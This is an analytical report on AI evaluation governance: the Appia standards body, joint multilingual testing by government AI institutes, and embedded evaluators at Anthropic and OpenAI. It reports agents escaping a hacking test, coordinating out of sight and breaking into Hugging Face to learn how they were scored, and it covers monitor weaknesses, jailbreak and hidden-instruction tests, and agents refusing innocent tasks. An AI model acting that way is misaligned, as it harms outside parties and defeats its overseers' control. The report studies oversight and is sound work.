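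Appia's solution is "evidence pass-through". The model's developer shows that the model meets the relevant criteria, and everyone further down the supply chain can rely on that evidence. Each company then assesses only its own part. If 1,000 employers use the same model and each would have spent $50,000 assessing it, one shared assessment would save nearly $50 million. Small employers, which could not have afforded their own assessments, would get better evidence than they have now.

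However, evidence about the parts may not add up to evidence about the whole. Suppose a standard requires the recruitment tool to handle at least 95% of applications correctly. The model, the adaptation and the connecting software each handle 98% correctly, so each passes on its own. If their errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the complete tool gets

$$0.98^3 \approx 94\%$$

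right and fails. The evidence also depends on conditions. A developer may have tested the model without access to email, and a customer may then connect it to every employee's inbox. Evidence that passes down the chain therefore has to identify the exact version, the tools it could use and the changes that would make the result invalid. Somebody also has to test the finished system.

Reuse also spreads mistakes. If the original assessor missed a flaw, all 1,000 employers inherit it, and none has much reason to check again. Barr's worry about every bank relying on the Fed's models applies here.

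### Appia's members and their powers

Appia's members write the specifications in working groups open to all members, according to the Appia Foundation. Appia has steering, general and contributor members. General members can influence all of the work, while contributors take part in particular areas. A steering committee will decide whether Appia also develops its own assessment schemes. The public description does not cover how members qualify for the steering committee or how votes are counted.

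Four of Appia's founders supply AI models, platforms or chips, and six are industrial, telecoms or payments companies that use AI. Nemko assesses AI systems, Naaia sells compliance tools, and Armilla AI insures AI. None of the founders is a university, a government or a charity. Appia plans an advisory board for those groups, but companies would write the specifications. The specifications will be free to read and use, although some will refer to ISO standards that people may have to buy. Only those who join Appia can contribute to them.

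Membership has grown since the launch. OPAQUE (2026), which sells technology that keeps data encrypted while AI uses it, joined in July and aims to contribute its work on hardware-backed evidence to open standards. Such evidence may well be useful, but companies can also have a commercial reason to join, since a specification that calls for a member's technology can increase demand for it.

Appia launched with a white paper. Nemko said its plans for 2026 included a fuller version and detailed specifications in August, followed by a webinar, a newsletter and a conference. By early December there was no public sign of the specifications, so outsiders could not judge how demanding they were.

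Appia states that meeting its specifications will not establish compliance with the law. Only a regulator or court can decide that. But the specifications could acquire legal force. The organisation within the Linux Foundation that hosts Appia can submit finished specifications to ISO for a vote by national bodies, and it has turned specifications for tracking software components into ISO standards this way. In California, a developer could cite Appia's specifications when it explains how it follows "industry-consensus best practices" under SB 53, even if no government has examined them.

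### Should companies write the criteria for checking themselves?

The best argument for letting AI developers help write the standards is that they know things nobody else does. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what a report on a frontier evaluation should disclose, including the tools the model had, the methods used to bring out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the result. People who have run many such tests are more likely to know which of these details can change the result. A committee without them might write a standard that nobody could follow or, worse, one that unsafe systems could easily pass.

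In theory, industry bodies can also move faster than national delegations, which matters because a standard for testing AI agents would be of little use if it took four years to write. JTC 21's record supports this argument, but Appia's doesn't yet, because Appia seems to have missed its first deadline for specifications.

The choice of host matters too. *Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework* argues that any one of the large companies would probably have written a framework to suit itself, whereas rivals can work together under a neutral organisation. This is true, and a neutral host should stop Google from writing rules that only Google can meet, but it does much less about interests that the companies share. All the AI developers would benefit from cheap assessments and thresholds that their current models already pass, so none of those on the committee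 has a reason to object.

The other members may resist somewhat. Armilla loses money if it insures systems that later fail, so it should want tests that predict failure. An industrial company such as Siemens doesn't want to buy an unreliable model. But neither has much reason to insist on tests for a catastrophe that would mostly harm strangers. An assessor, meanwhile, earns fees from criteria that many clients are willing to use.

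Companies should therefore help write the methods, while others decide what result is good enough. Developers may be best placed to say how to count a model's attempts at breaking into a network, which is mostly a technical question. But whether a 30% success rate is acceptable depends on how much danger other people should bear. Florida separates these roles in a similar way for hurricane models. The modelling companies supply the models but have no seat on the commission that accepts them.

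Before giving an industry standard any legal weight, a regulator could set the thresholds itself and require the standard's writers to publish their drafts, votes and rejected proposals, and every participant's employer. It should also pay independent experts to attend from the first draft, since a public comment period at the end mainly lets people object to choices already made. And it would need enough technical staff of its own to recognise a serious objection, which NIST lacked when it adopted the NSA's random-number generator.

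## Joint AI testing by governments: who runs the tests

A few governments have begun hiring the kind of technical staff that NIST lacked when it relied on the NSA. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart, also founded as a safety institute, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within NIST. Both employ researchers who test AI models.

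The UK and the US have belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes since November 2024, along with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, according to UK AISI. China is not a member. In late 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have published three joint tests of AI models, which are the best evidence so far of how governments share this work and who controls it.

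### What anyone can use and what needs permission

AI companies gain from tests that make their models look safe, and outside testers may depend on those companies for future contracts. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, therefore recommends that public bodies do more of the work where a failure would be especially harmful or the test requires classified information. A test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons could meet both conditions. The paper also notes that government testing is expensive and does little to help independent testers grow.

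Governments have made some of their testing tools available to everyone. In May 2024 the British institute released Inspect, free software for writing and running AI tests. An evaluator supplies the tasks, chooses which tools the model can use and sets a scoring method. Inspect then runs the model and records each step, so someone else can repeat the test with the same settings. Singapore's Moonshot is similar. Many ready-made tests are also public, though the institutes keep the most dangerous ones secret.

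Anyone with enough computing power can test a model whose weights are public, but testing an unreleased model normally requires the developer's agreement. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Later that year it worked with the British institute to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Neither institute could have forced the companies to take part. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position, because the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model in some circumstances.

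These agreements can benefit both the public and the company. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

But an institute that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid upsetting them, especially if it wants to test their next models. Its government may also want their investment. Britain announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day it renamed its institute. Public ownership alone therefore can't guarantee independence, though none of this shows that the British institute's tests are biased.

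### From exam questions to AI agents

In its first exercise, the network avoided much of the access problem by testing Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with public weights. The United States, Britain and Singapore led this pilot in November 2024 and used three existing tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American institute ran an academic knowledge test in 14 languages, and that the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

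The members also wanted to know whether they could compare their results. According to NIST, they ran the model on both Inspect and Moonshot, debugged the code together and discussed how differences in method affected the scores. Without this work, two governments could disagree about a model only because they had used different settings.

In February 2025 the network moved on to safeguards. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. (A separate part of the exercise, led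 by Britain, covered cybersecurity.)

One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, with a gap of up to about 10 to 15%. They were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did better in some other languages than in English.

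A third AI model first judged each answer, and then people checked it. In one example, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model being tested explained what kind of hair would work and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted the answer because it contained a warning, but the human judge rejected it because it still helped the user.

Human and AI judges disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Errors that large could hide the whole gap between English and another language, or create a false one. The published safety figures avoid this problem because they use the human judgements, but an institute that dropped the human checkers to save money could not trust its comparison between languages.

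Testers also needed local knowledge, because an accurately translated prompt can still fail to test what it was meant to test. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did so under Canadian law.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, examined AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

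For the fraud and leaks part, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks with simulated tools in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, while Cantonese and Malay were dropped. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

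The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. An agent could fail by doing harm, but also by refusing an innocent task or, in some cases, by being unable to use its tools, so these figures are less alarming than they look next to the earlier exercise. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. The pass rate therefore depends on both safety and competence, and a more capable agent might fail less often but do more harm when it failed.

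The samples were also small. If a model passes 40% of 156 tasks, the usual margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{156}} \approx 0.077,$$

or almost eight percentage points either way. The English pass rate was slightly higher overall, but the pattern did not hold for both models or every kind of task. Seah and colleagues treated the figures cautiously and concentrated on the methods.

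AI judges were less reliable at assessing agents than conversations. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. For instance, when a task required an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, the AI judges classified the request as innocent. The judges were usually more lenient than people, so relying on them alone would tend to make agents look safer than they are.

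### Who designed the tests and who could run them

Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the third exercise, including tasks on phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues use this split between writing and running tests to ask what a country or research group needs to evaluate AI independently.

They separate two kinds of authority. Design authority means deciding what counts as harm, which tasks to set and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, money and access to models that the test needs. An evaluator is independent to the extent that it can, without anyone else's approval, choose what to test, run and repeat the test, publish the results and continue operating.

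Adan and colleagues first applied this to 12 African projects from November 2022 to December 2025, selected from more than 200 candidate sources. In four of the projects, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design. Two of these were Kenya's parts in the joint exercises. In the third, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans, and researchers in Spain designed and ran the evaluation. The work needed only one consumer-grade graphics card, so a shortage of hardware doesn't explain this division of work. The fourth was an American study of medical AI that took knowledge of herbal remedies from published African sources and had no authors at African institutions.

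Africans led the design of five other projects but did not control the infrastructure. The research community Masakhane translated questions into six African languages for the Uhura benchmark, then tested OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' online services. OpenAI provided some of the credits for free, and several co-authors worked there. Masakhane's AfroBench covered 64 African languages but also depended on temporary credits. IrokoBench relied on five short-term sources of support. The other two projects, a Kenyan critique of an OpenAI medical benchmark and a Rwandan-led review of AI in universities, did not run any models.

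African teams led the design of three projects and controlled at least part of the infrastructure. The Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI tested speech recognition with about 20 hours of computing time that a foundation grant paid for. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets for testing whether AI can recognise sentiment in local languages, and used their own computers and paid cloud services. Lelapa AI, a South African company, relied on free credits from Microsoft, which could withdraw them.

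Only Sunbird and SAfriSenti reached high independence. Teams with design authority but no infrastructure authority reached partial independence at most. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The result also depends on how they classify funding. They treat a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the agreed period, but a grant runs out just as credits do. If they had given more weight to what happens after the grant ends, Sunbird might have looked less independent.

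They then coded the role of every network member in the three joint exercises, which produced 29 records. The United States has only two records because it did not take part in the third exercise. In the table, "supporting work" means translating, judging answers, or analysing or commenting on results.

| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
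| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| Japan | No role recorded | Led and ran models | Supporting work |
| United States | Led and ran models | Supporting work | Absent |
| Australia | No role recorded | Ran models and added to the design | Ran models and added to the design |
| France | No role recorded | Added to the design | Ran models and added to the design |
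| South Korea | No role recorded | Supporting work | Ran models and added to the design |
| EU AI Office | No role recorded | Supporting work | Ran models |
| Kenya | No role recorded | Supporting work | Added to the design |
| Canada | No role recorded | Supporting work | Supporting work |

Kenya's influence over design grew. In the second exercise it judged and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and by the third it was one of only two members outside the leadership to write new tasks. But Singapore's framework determined how everyone scored them. Kiswahili was also among the languages in which the AI judges were least reliable. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice the judges' mistakes but had little control over the scoring system that produced them.

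Canada is rich and has many AI researchers, yet it has no recorded model runs either, which makes national poverty a less convincing explanation. Canada translated prompts, judged answers and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. Both Canada and Kenya may have been happy with that job, but the documents do not show whether a member chose its role or had no alternative.

The records have other gaps. The pilot's report named only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records contain no role. A missing role may mean only that nobody wrote it down. The study covers only African projects with enough public documentation, so they may not be typical. Three researchers coded each project and settled their disagreements by discussion, but they did not publish how often they disagreed. Kenya's two joint exercises also count among the African projects, so the second part of the study is not fully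 independent evidence for the first.

Adan and colleagues conclude that more resources on the same terms would not give Kenya control. That is convincing for closed models, because the developer can end access however much Kenya spends. It is less convincing for the multilingual exercise, which used downloadable models and whose organisers put the test data and software online. Kenya could probably repeat that test without anyone's permission if it had the staff and computing power. Money could solve much of the problem in that case, as long as the donor did not choose the tests.

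For future exercises, they recommend that each member lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and receive computing power and model access directly. This would give members more independence, but ten scoring systems would make results much harder to compare. As a reasonable compromise, the network could run a small common set of tests the same way everywhere, while each member also designed and ran its own.

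### Experts, governments and shared reports

Countries can also share the work of interpreting evidence. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member governments. Scientists, mostly unpaid, review published research and write long reports for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. Government delegates then go through each report's summary line by line and approve it by consensus. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts the full report.

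This gives the summary unusual political standing, because a government that has approved every sentence can't easily dismiss it afterwards. But sentence-by-sentence approval also gives governments many chances to remove things they dislike. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had cut almost 75% of the corresponding section of the summary. The chapter itself survived, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary. A full round of IPCC reports also takes five to seven years, by which time an assessment of AI would describe models no longer in use.

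Experts control the text of the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned it after a summit in Britain in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated an advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. Panel members could comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decided the final text. They published a second edition in February 2026 and shorter updates in between.

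No government can remove a paragraph from this report, and the writers can respond to new evidence within months. But governments that have not approved the text can more easily ignore it. The United States nominated a panel member for the first edition but did not back the second. Under the IPCC's rules, the other countries might have had to weaken the report to keep American support. The experts instead kept their text, but it lost some political influence. That seems the better trade-off for a subject that changes this quickly.

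The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is somewhere between the two. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appoints its 40 members for three years on the Secretary-General's recommendation. They serve as individuals, and no more than two can come from the same country. Governments have a say in who writes the reports but don't approve the text line by line. The panel's main product is a yearly summary of the evidence, and it was due to present the first in Geneva in July 2026.

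The UN panel represents far more countries than the network does, including those that build no advanced AI but would suffer from its failures. This gives it a better claim to speak for the world, but it lacks the unanimous support that an IPCC summary has. The UN General Assembly approved the panel's first 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel's mandate also covers only non-military AI, which excludes some of the uses that worry governments most.

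None of these three bodies runs its own tests. If a developer keeps a result secret, or nobody has tested a safeguard in Kiswahili, a panel can report that the evidence is missing but can't produce it. Shared reports therefore depend on somebody else paying for the testing.

### Who pays when a large member steps back

Suppose a set of safety tests costs £12 million and ten countries would each gain £3 million from it. Together they would gain £30 million, but a country that paid for the tests alone would lose £9 million. Each would prefer the others to pay, because it could use the published tests without paying.

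Now suppose one of the ten has most of the AI companies and would gain £15 million. It would pay the full cost even if nobody else contributed. Blomquist and colleagues call this a "privileged group", the economist Mancur Olson's term for a group in which some members want a public good enough to provide it whatever others do. If that country loses interest and its gain falls to £3 million, the tests are still worth far more to the group than they cost, but no country has enough reason to pay for them alone.

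The United States' reduced role in the network has partly tested this idea. It was one of the three leaders of the pilot, but its only recorded contribution to the second exercise was comments on the cybersecurity analysis, and it was absent from the third. It did not leave the network, however. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed it among the attendees at a 2025 meeting of the network's directors, and CAISI hosted the members in San Diego that December, according to NIST.

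Joint testing continued, and the number of members that ran models rose from three in the pilot to four in the second exercise and six in the third. Singapore and Britain led each time. In December 2025, the British department responsible for the AI Security Institute announced that Britain would coordinate the network (DSIT, 2025). Blomquist and colleagues suggest that countries with advanced AI that are not part of the main rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs". Singapore has done much of what they describe.

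Even so, Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The network has turned to written guidance instead. Its members discussed automated testing in San Diego, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a later meeting in Seoul that continued the work. In July 2026 the network published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide to good practice. Nobody has shown that the American retreat caused this change. Guidance takes fewer resources than testing, and members may also have wanted to settle their methods first.

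The United States has kept some influence over that guidance. NIST says the preliminary agreement in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guide to automated tests. It also lists reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence among its aims. A country can therefore do less of the testing and still help write the guidance. Kenya was in roughly the opposite position in the third exercise.

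How much a large member's absence matters depends on the kind of work. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish between goods that need one excellent contribution and goods that are only as strong as their weakest part. Inspect is close to the first kind, since one institute can build it for everybody. Safeguards in different languages are closer to the second kind. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Kiswahili, an attacker in London can use a translator. Britain therefore has a selfish reason, apart from fairness, to pay for good testing in Kenya.

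If the United States and Britain stopped cooperating, the other members could share the cost of translators and computers, but more money would not restore access to unreleased models. Many of the leading developers are American, and the US government has more influence over them than the governments of Kenya or Singapore do. Britain has its own agreements with some of these companies.

The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), argues that sharing much of what is learned from safety research often benefits everyone, with little or no competitive disadvantage. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. This agreement is encouraging, particularly because it includes Chinese researchers, whose government is outside the network. But agreeing on research priorities doesn't commit anyone to funding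 them, and countries still have good reasons to keep some tests secret.

Blomquist and colleagues also warn that calling safety a global public good can make it everybody's responsibility and so weaken the pressure on the companies and countries that create most of the risk. Governments could respond by charging large AI developers for public testing, much as the Federal Reserve charges large banks for supervision. Developers would have to pay a fixed fee by law and would have no say in which institute tested their models, what it tested or what it published. Some of the money could pay for computers and permanent staff in countries such as Kenya, so they would not have to wait for another member to run their tests.

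## Embedded evaluators: outside inspectors inside AI companies

Governments usually test AI models shortly before or after release, which is too late to catch problems that arise while a company is training or testing a model. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, which are third-party organisations that test a developer's systems or safety practices from inside the company, with access to internal models, records and staff. They can see far more than a government institute that receives a nearly finished model. But the company decides which evaluators to admit and negotiates what they can see and publish.

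### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Between 11 and 13 July, agents got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

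Those figures come from an investigation by METR, a Californian nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. OpenAI first offered their three researchers two days on site. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, this grew to six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

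OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood said they also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that a tougher approach would deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. This unusually candid admission shows the main weakness of embedded evaluation, which is that evaluators depend on developers for access.

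### A pilot with a private report

METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, each sending one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some of its technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and lent them computers that stayed in the building.

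The evaluators found several weaknesses in the systems OpenAI uses to monitor and restrict its agents. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what it had redacted. Keeping the full report private is easy to defend, since it could have helped people evade the monitoring. Secrecy about the redactions is harder to defend, because saying that a paragraph was removed doesn't reveal the exploit it described, and without that information readers can't tell whether the summary has an important gap. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

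### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". The same day, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match this and give the evaluators "employee-like access".

The evaluators then set out what they thought such a promise should mean. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, more than 100 researchers and practitioners listed five conditions:

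- Evaluators should be independent. AI companies should not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make any payment depend on the findings.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. Companies should redact only for a limited time and only to protect a few critical interests, such as security and privacy.
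- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that survives such conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The companies initially took a quite different position in private. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Both companies worried that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators as they worked.

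### METR's desk at Anthropic

By mid-October Anthropic had moved a long way towards meeting the letter's conditions, at least for one organisation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff have office space, company computers and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. Other METR researchers who work with Anthropic can't see the embedded team's work, which reduces the risk of leaks.

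Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted text.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. A probationary period is reasonable for protecting secrets, but it means a new evaluator has to impress the company it is checking before it can criticise that company freely.

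The consulting firm Accenture was Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator. Its AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards, and the two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand such work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, including Anthropic's models. This is the kind of commercial relationship that the open letter was meant to rule out, though it doesn't mean Faculty's reports will be dishonest.

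Two reports that METR published on 5 November are a useful test of how freely it can write. They came from an earlier review that Anthropic describes as separate from the embedded programme, but METR likewise had access to extensive private information and the right to disclose redactions. For about 11 weeks, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* summarises the main conclusion: Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and AI's help probably explained much of the increase.

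METR could state its conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks that worried METR.

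McCandlish's argument is good, but a company that wants to protect its lead could make it equally well, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. A second group of inspectors could check the redacted evidence in private, much as Florida's commission reviews hurricane modellers' trade secrets.

METR's other report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is more encouraging. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that depended entirely on the company's goodwill would have been tempted to leave out the second point.

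### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements cover different questions and give very different rights. The table compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Task and duration | Access to records and staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people spend four months checking whether models secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, code, training data and logs; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI may redact supporting evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable |
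| METR at OpenAI | A search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a wider test of monitoring is still under negotiation | Intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents; approved researchers | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses internally |
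| Goodfire at OpenAI | Watching training runs and helping to fix unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish some lessons |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, incidents and company practices | Roughly what internal risk assessors can see, with three exceptions; staff may talk freely | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |

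(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developers intend.)

Payment varies too. METR takes no money for its risk assessments and is funded by donations, but it acknowledges in *Featured Research* that companies have given it access and "tokens", which amount to free use of their models. OpenAI generally offers outside assessors compensation that doesn't depend on the result, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

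Goodfire is the hardest of the four to regard as an inspector. Its specialists study what happens inside a model as it works, and their main job at OpenAI is to help the company's researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should not treat it as independent assurance.

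### Whether this is employee-like access

Most critics agree that OpenAI chose credible organisations and gave them worthwhile questions, but they object that Altman promised something else. An employee who becomes suspicious can ask anyone in the company, search old conversations and investigate further based on what they find. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees.

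Suppose an OpenAI engineer knows that somebody switched off part of the monitoring system for a week. If she contacts Apollo and isn't on the approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her. If Apollo learns about the gap in monitoring from an approved employee, it can publish the fact only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. That is a valuable safeguard, but by then the engineer would probably have decided that talking was not worth the risk.

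That fear would be understandable, because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, according to thezvi. All three criticised the new agreements. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary, given that Altman had already promised employee-like access, nobody had a good answer.

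The assessments are also narrow in scope. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the company can dictate different terms to each assessor. None of the first assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A second project that Transluce plans for early 2027 comes closest. It would study how test results affect the decision to release a model, bringing an outsider close to the reasoning that companies now keep most private.

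OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. OpenAI also connects the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary document several AI companies signed in September, rather than to Altman's earlier promise.

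This arrangement has some merit. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) notes that METR can decide what to investigate within its assigned training run, and six weeks on a precise question may teach evaluators more than a year of unstructured time in the office. But an employee's access is considerably wider than a short, focused project allows, and the critics are right that OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised. Anthropic's published terms for METR come much closer, though Anthropic gives its other evaluators more limited rights.

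### Why honest evaluators might still go easy

Capture doesn't require a bribe. Suppose an evaluator expects its future work with a developer to be worth $2 million, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that work by 30 percentage points. Honesty then costs it $600,000 on average. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of anyone discovering that it had softened its report, and that discovery would cost it $5 million in lost reputation. Softening the report then costs only $250,000. In general, going easy pays when

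$$r \times V > p \times D,$$

where *V* is the value of the relationship, *r* is how much a harsh report raises the chance of losing it, *p* is the chance of discovery and *D* is the damage from discovery. In this example, someone would have to catch at least 12% of softened reports before honesty became the better choice. Alternatively, if the developer could not choose its evaluator, *r* would be zero and even a small chance of discovery would be enough.

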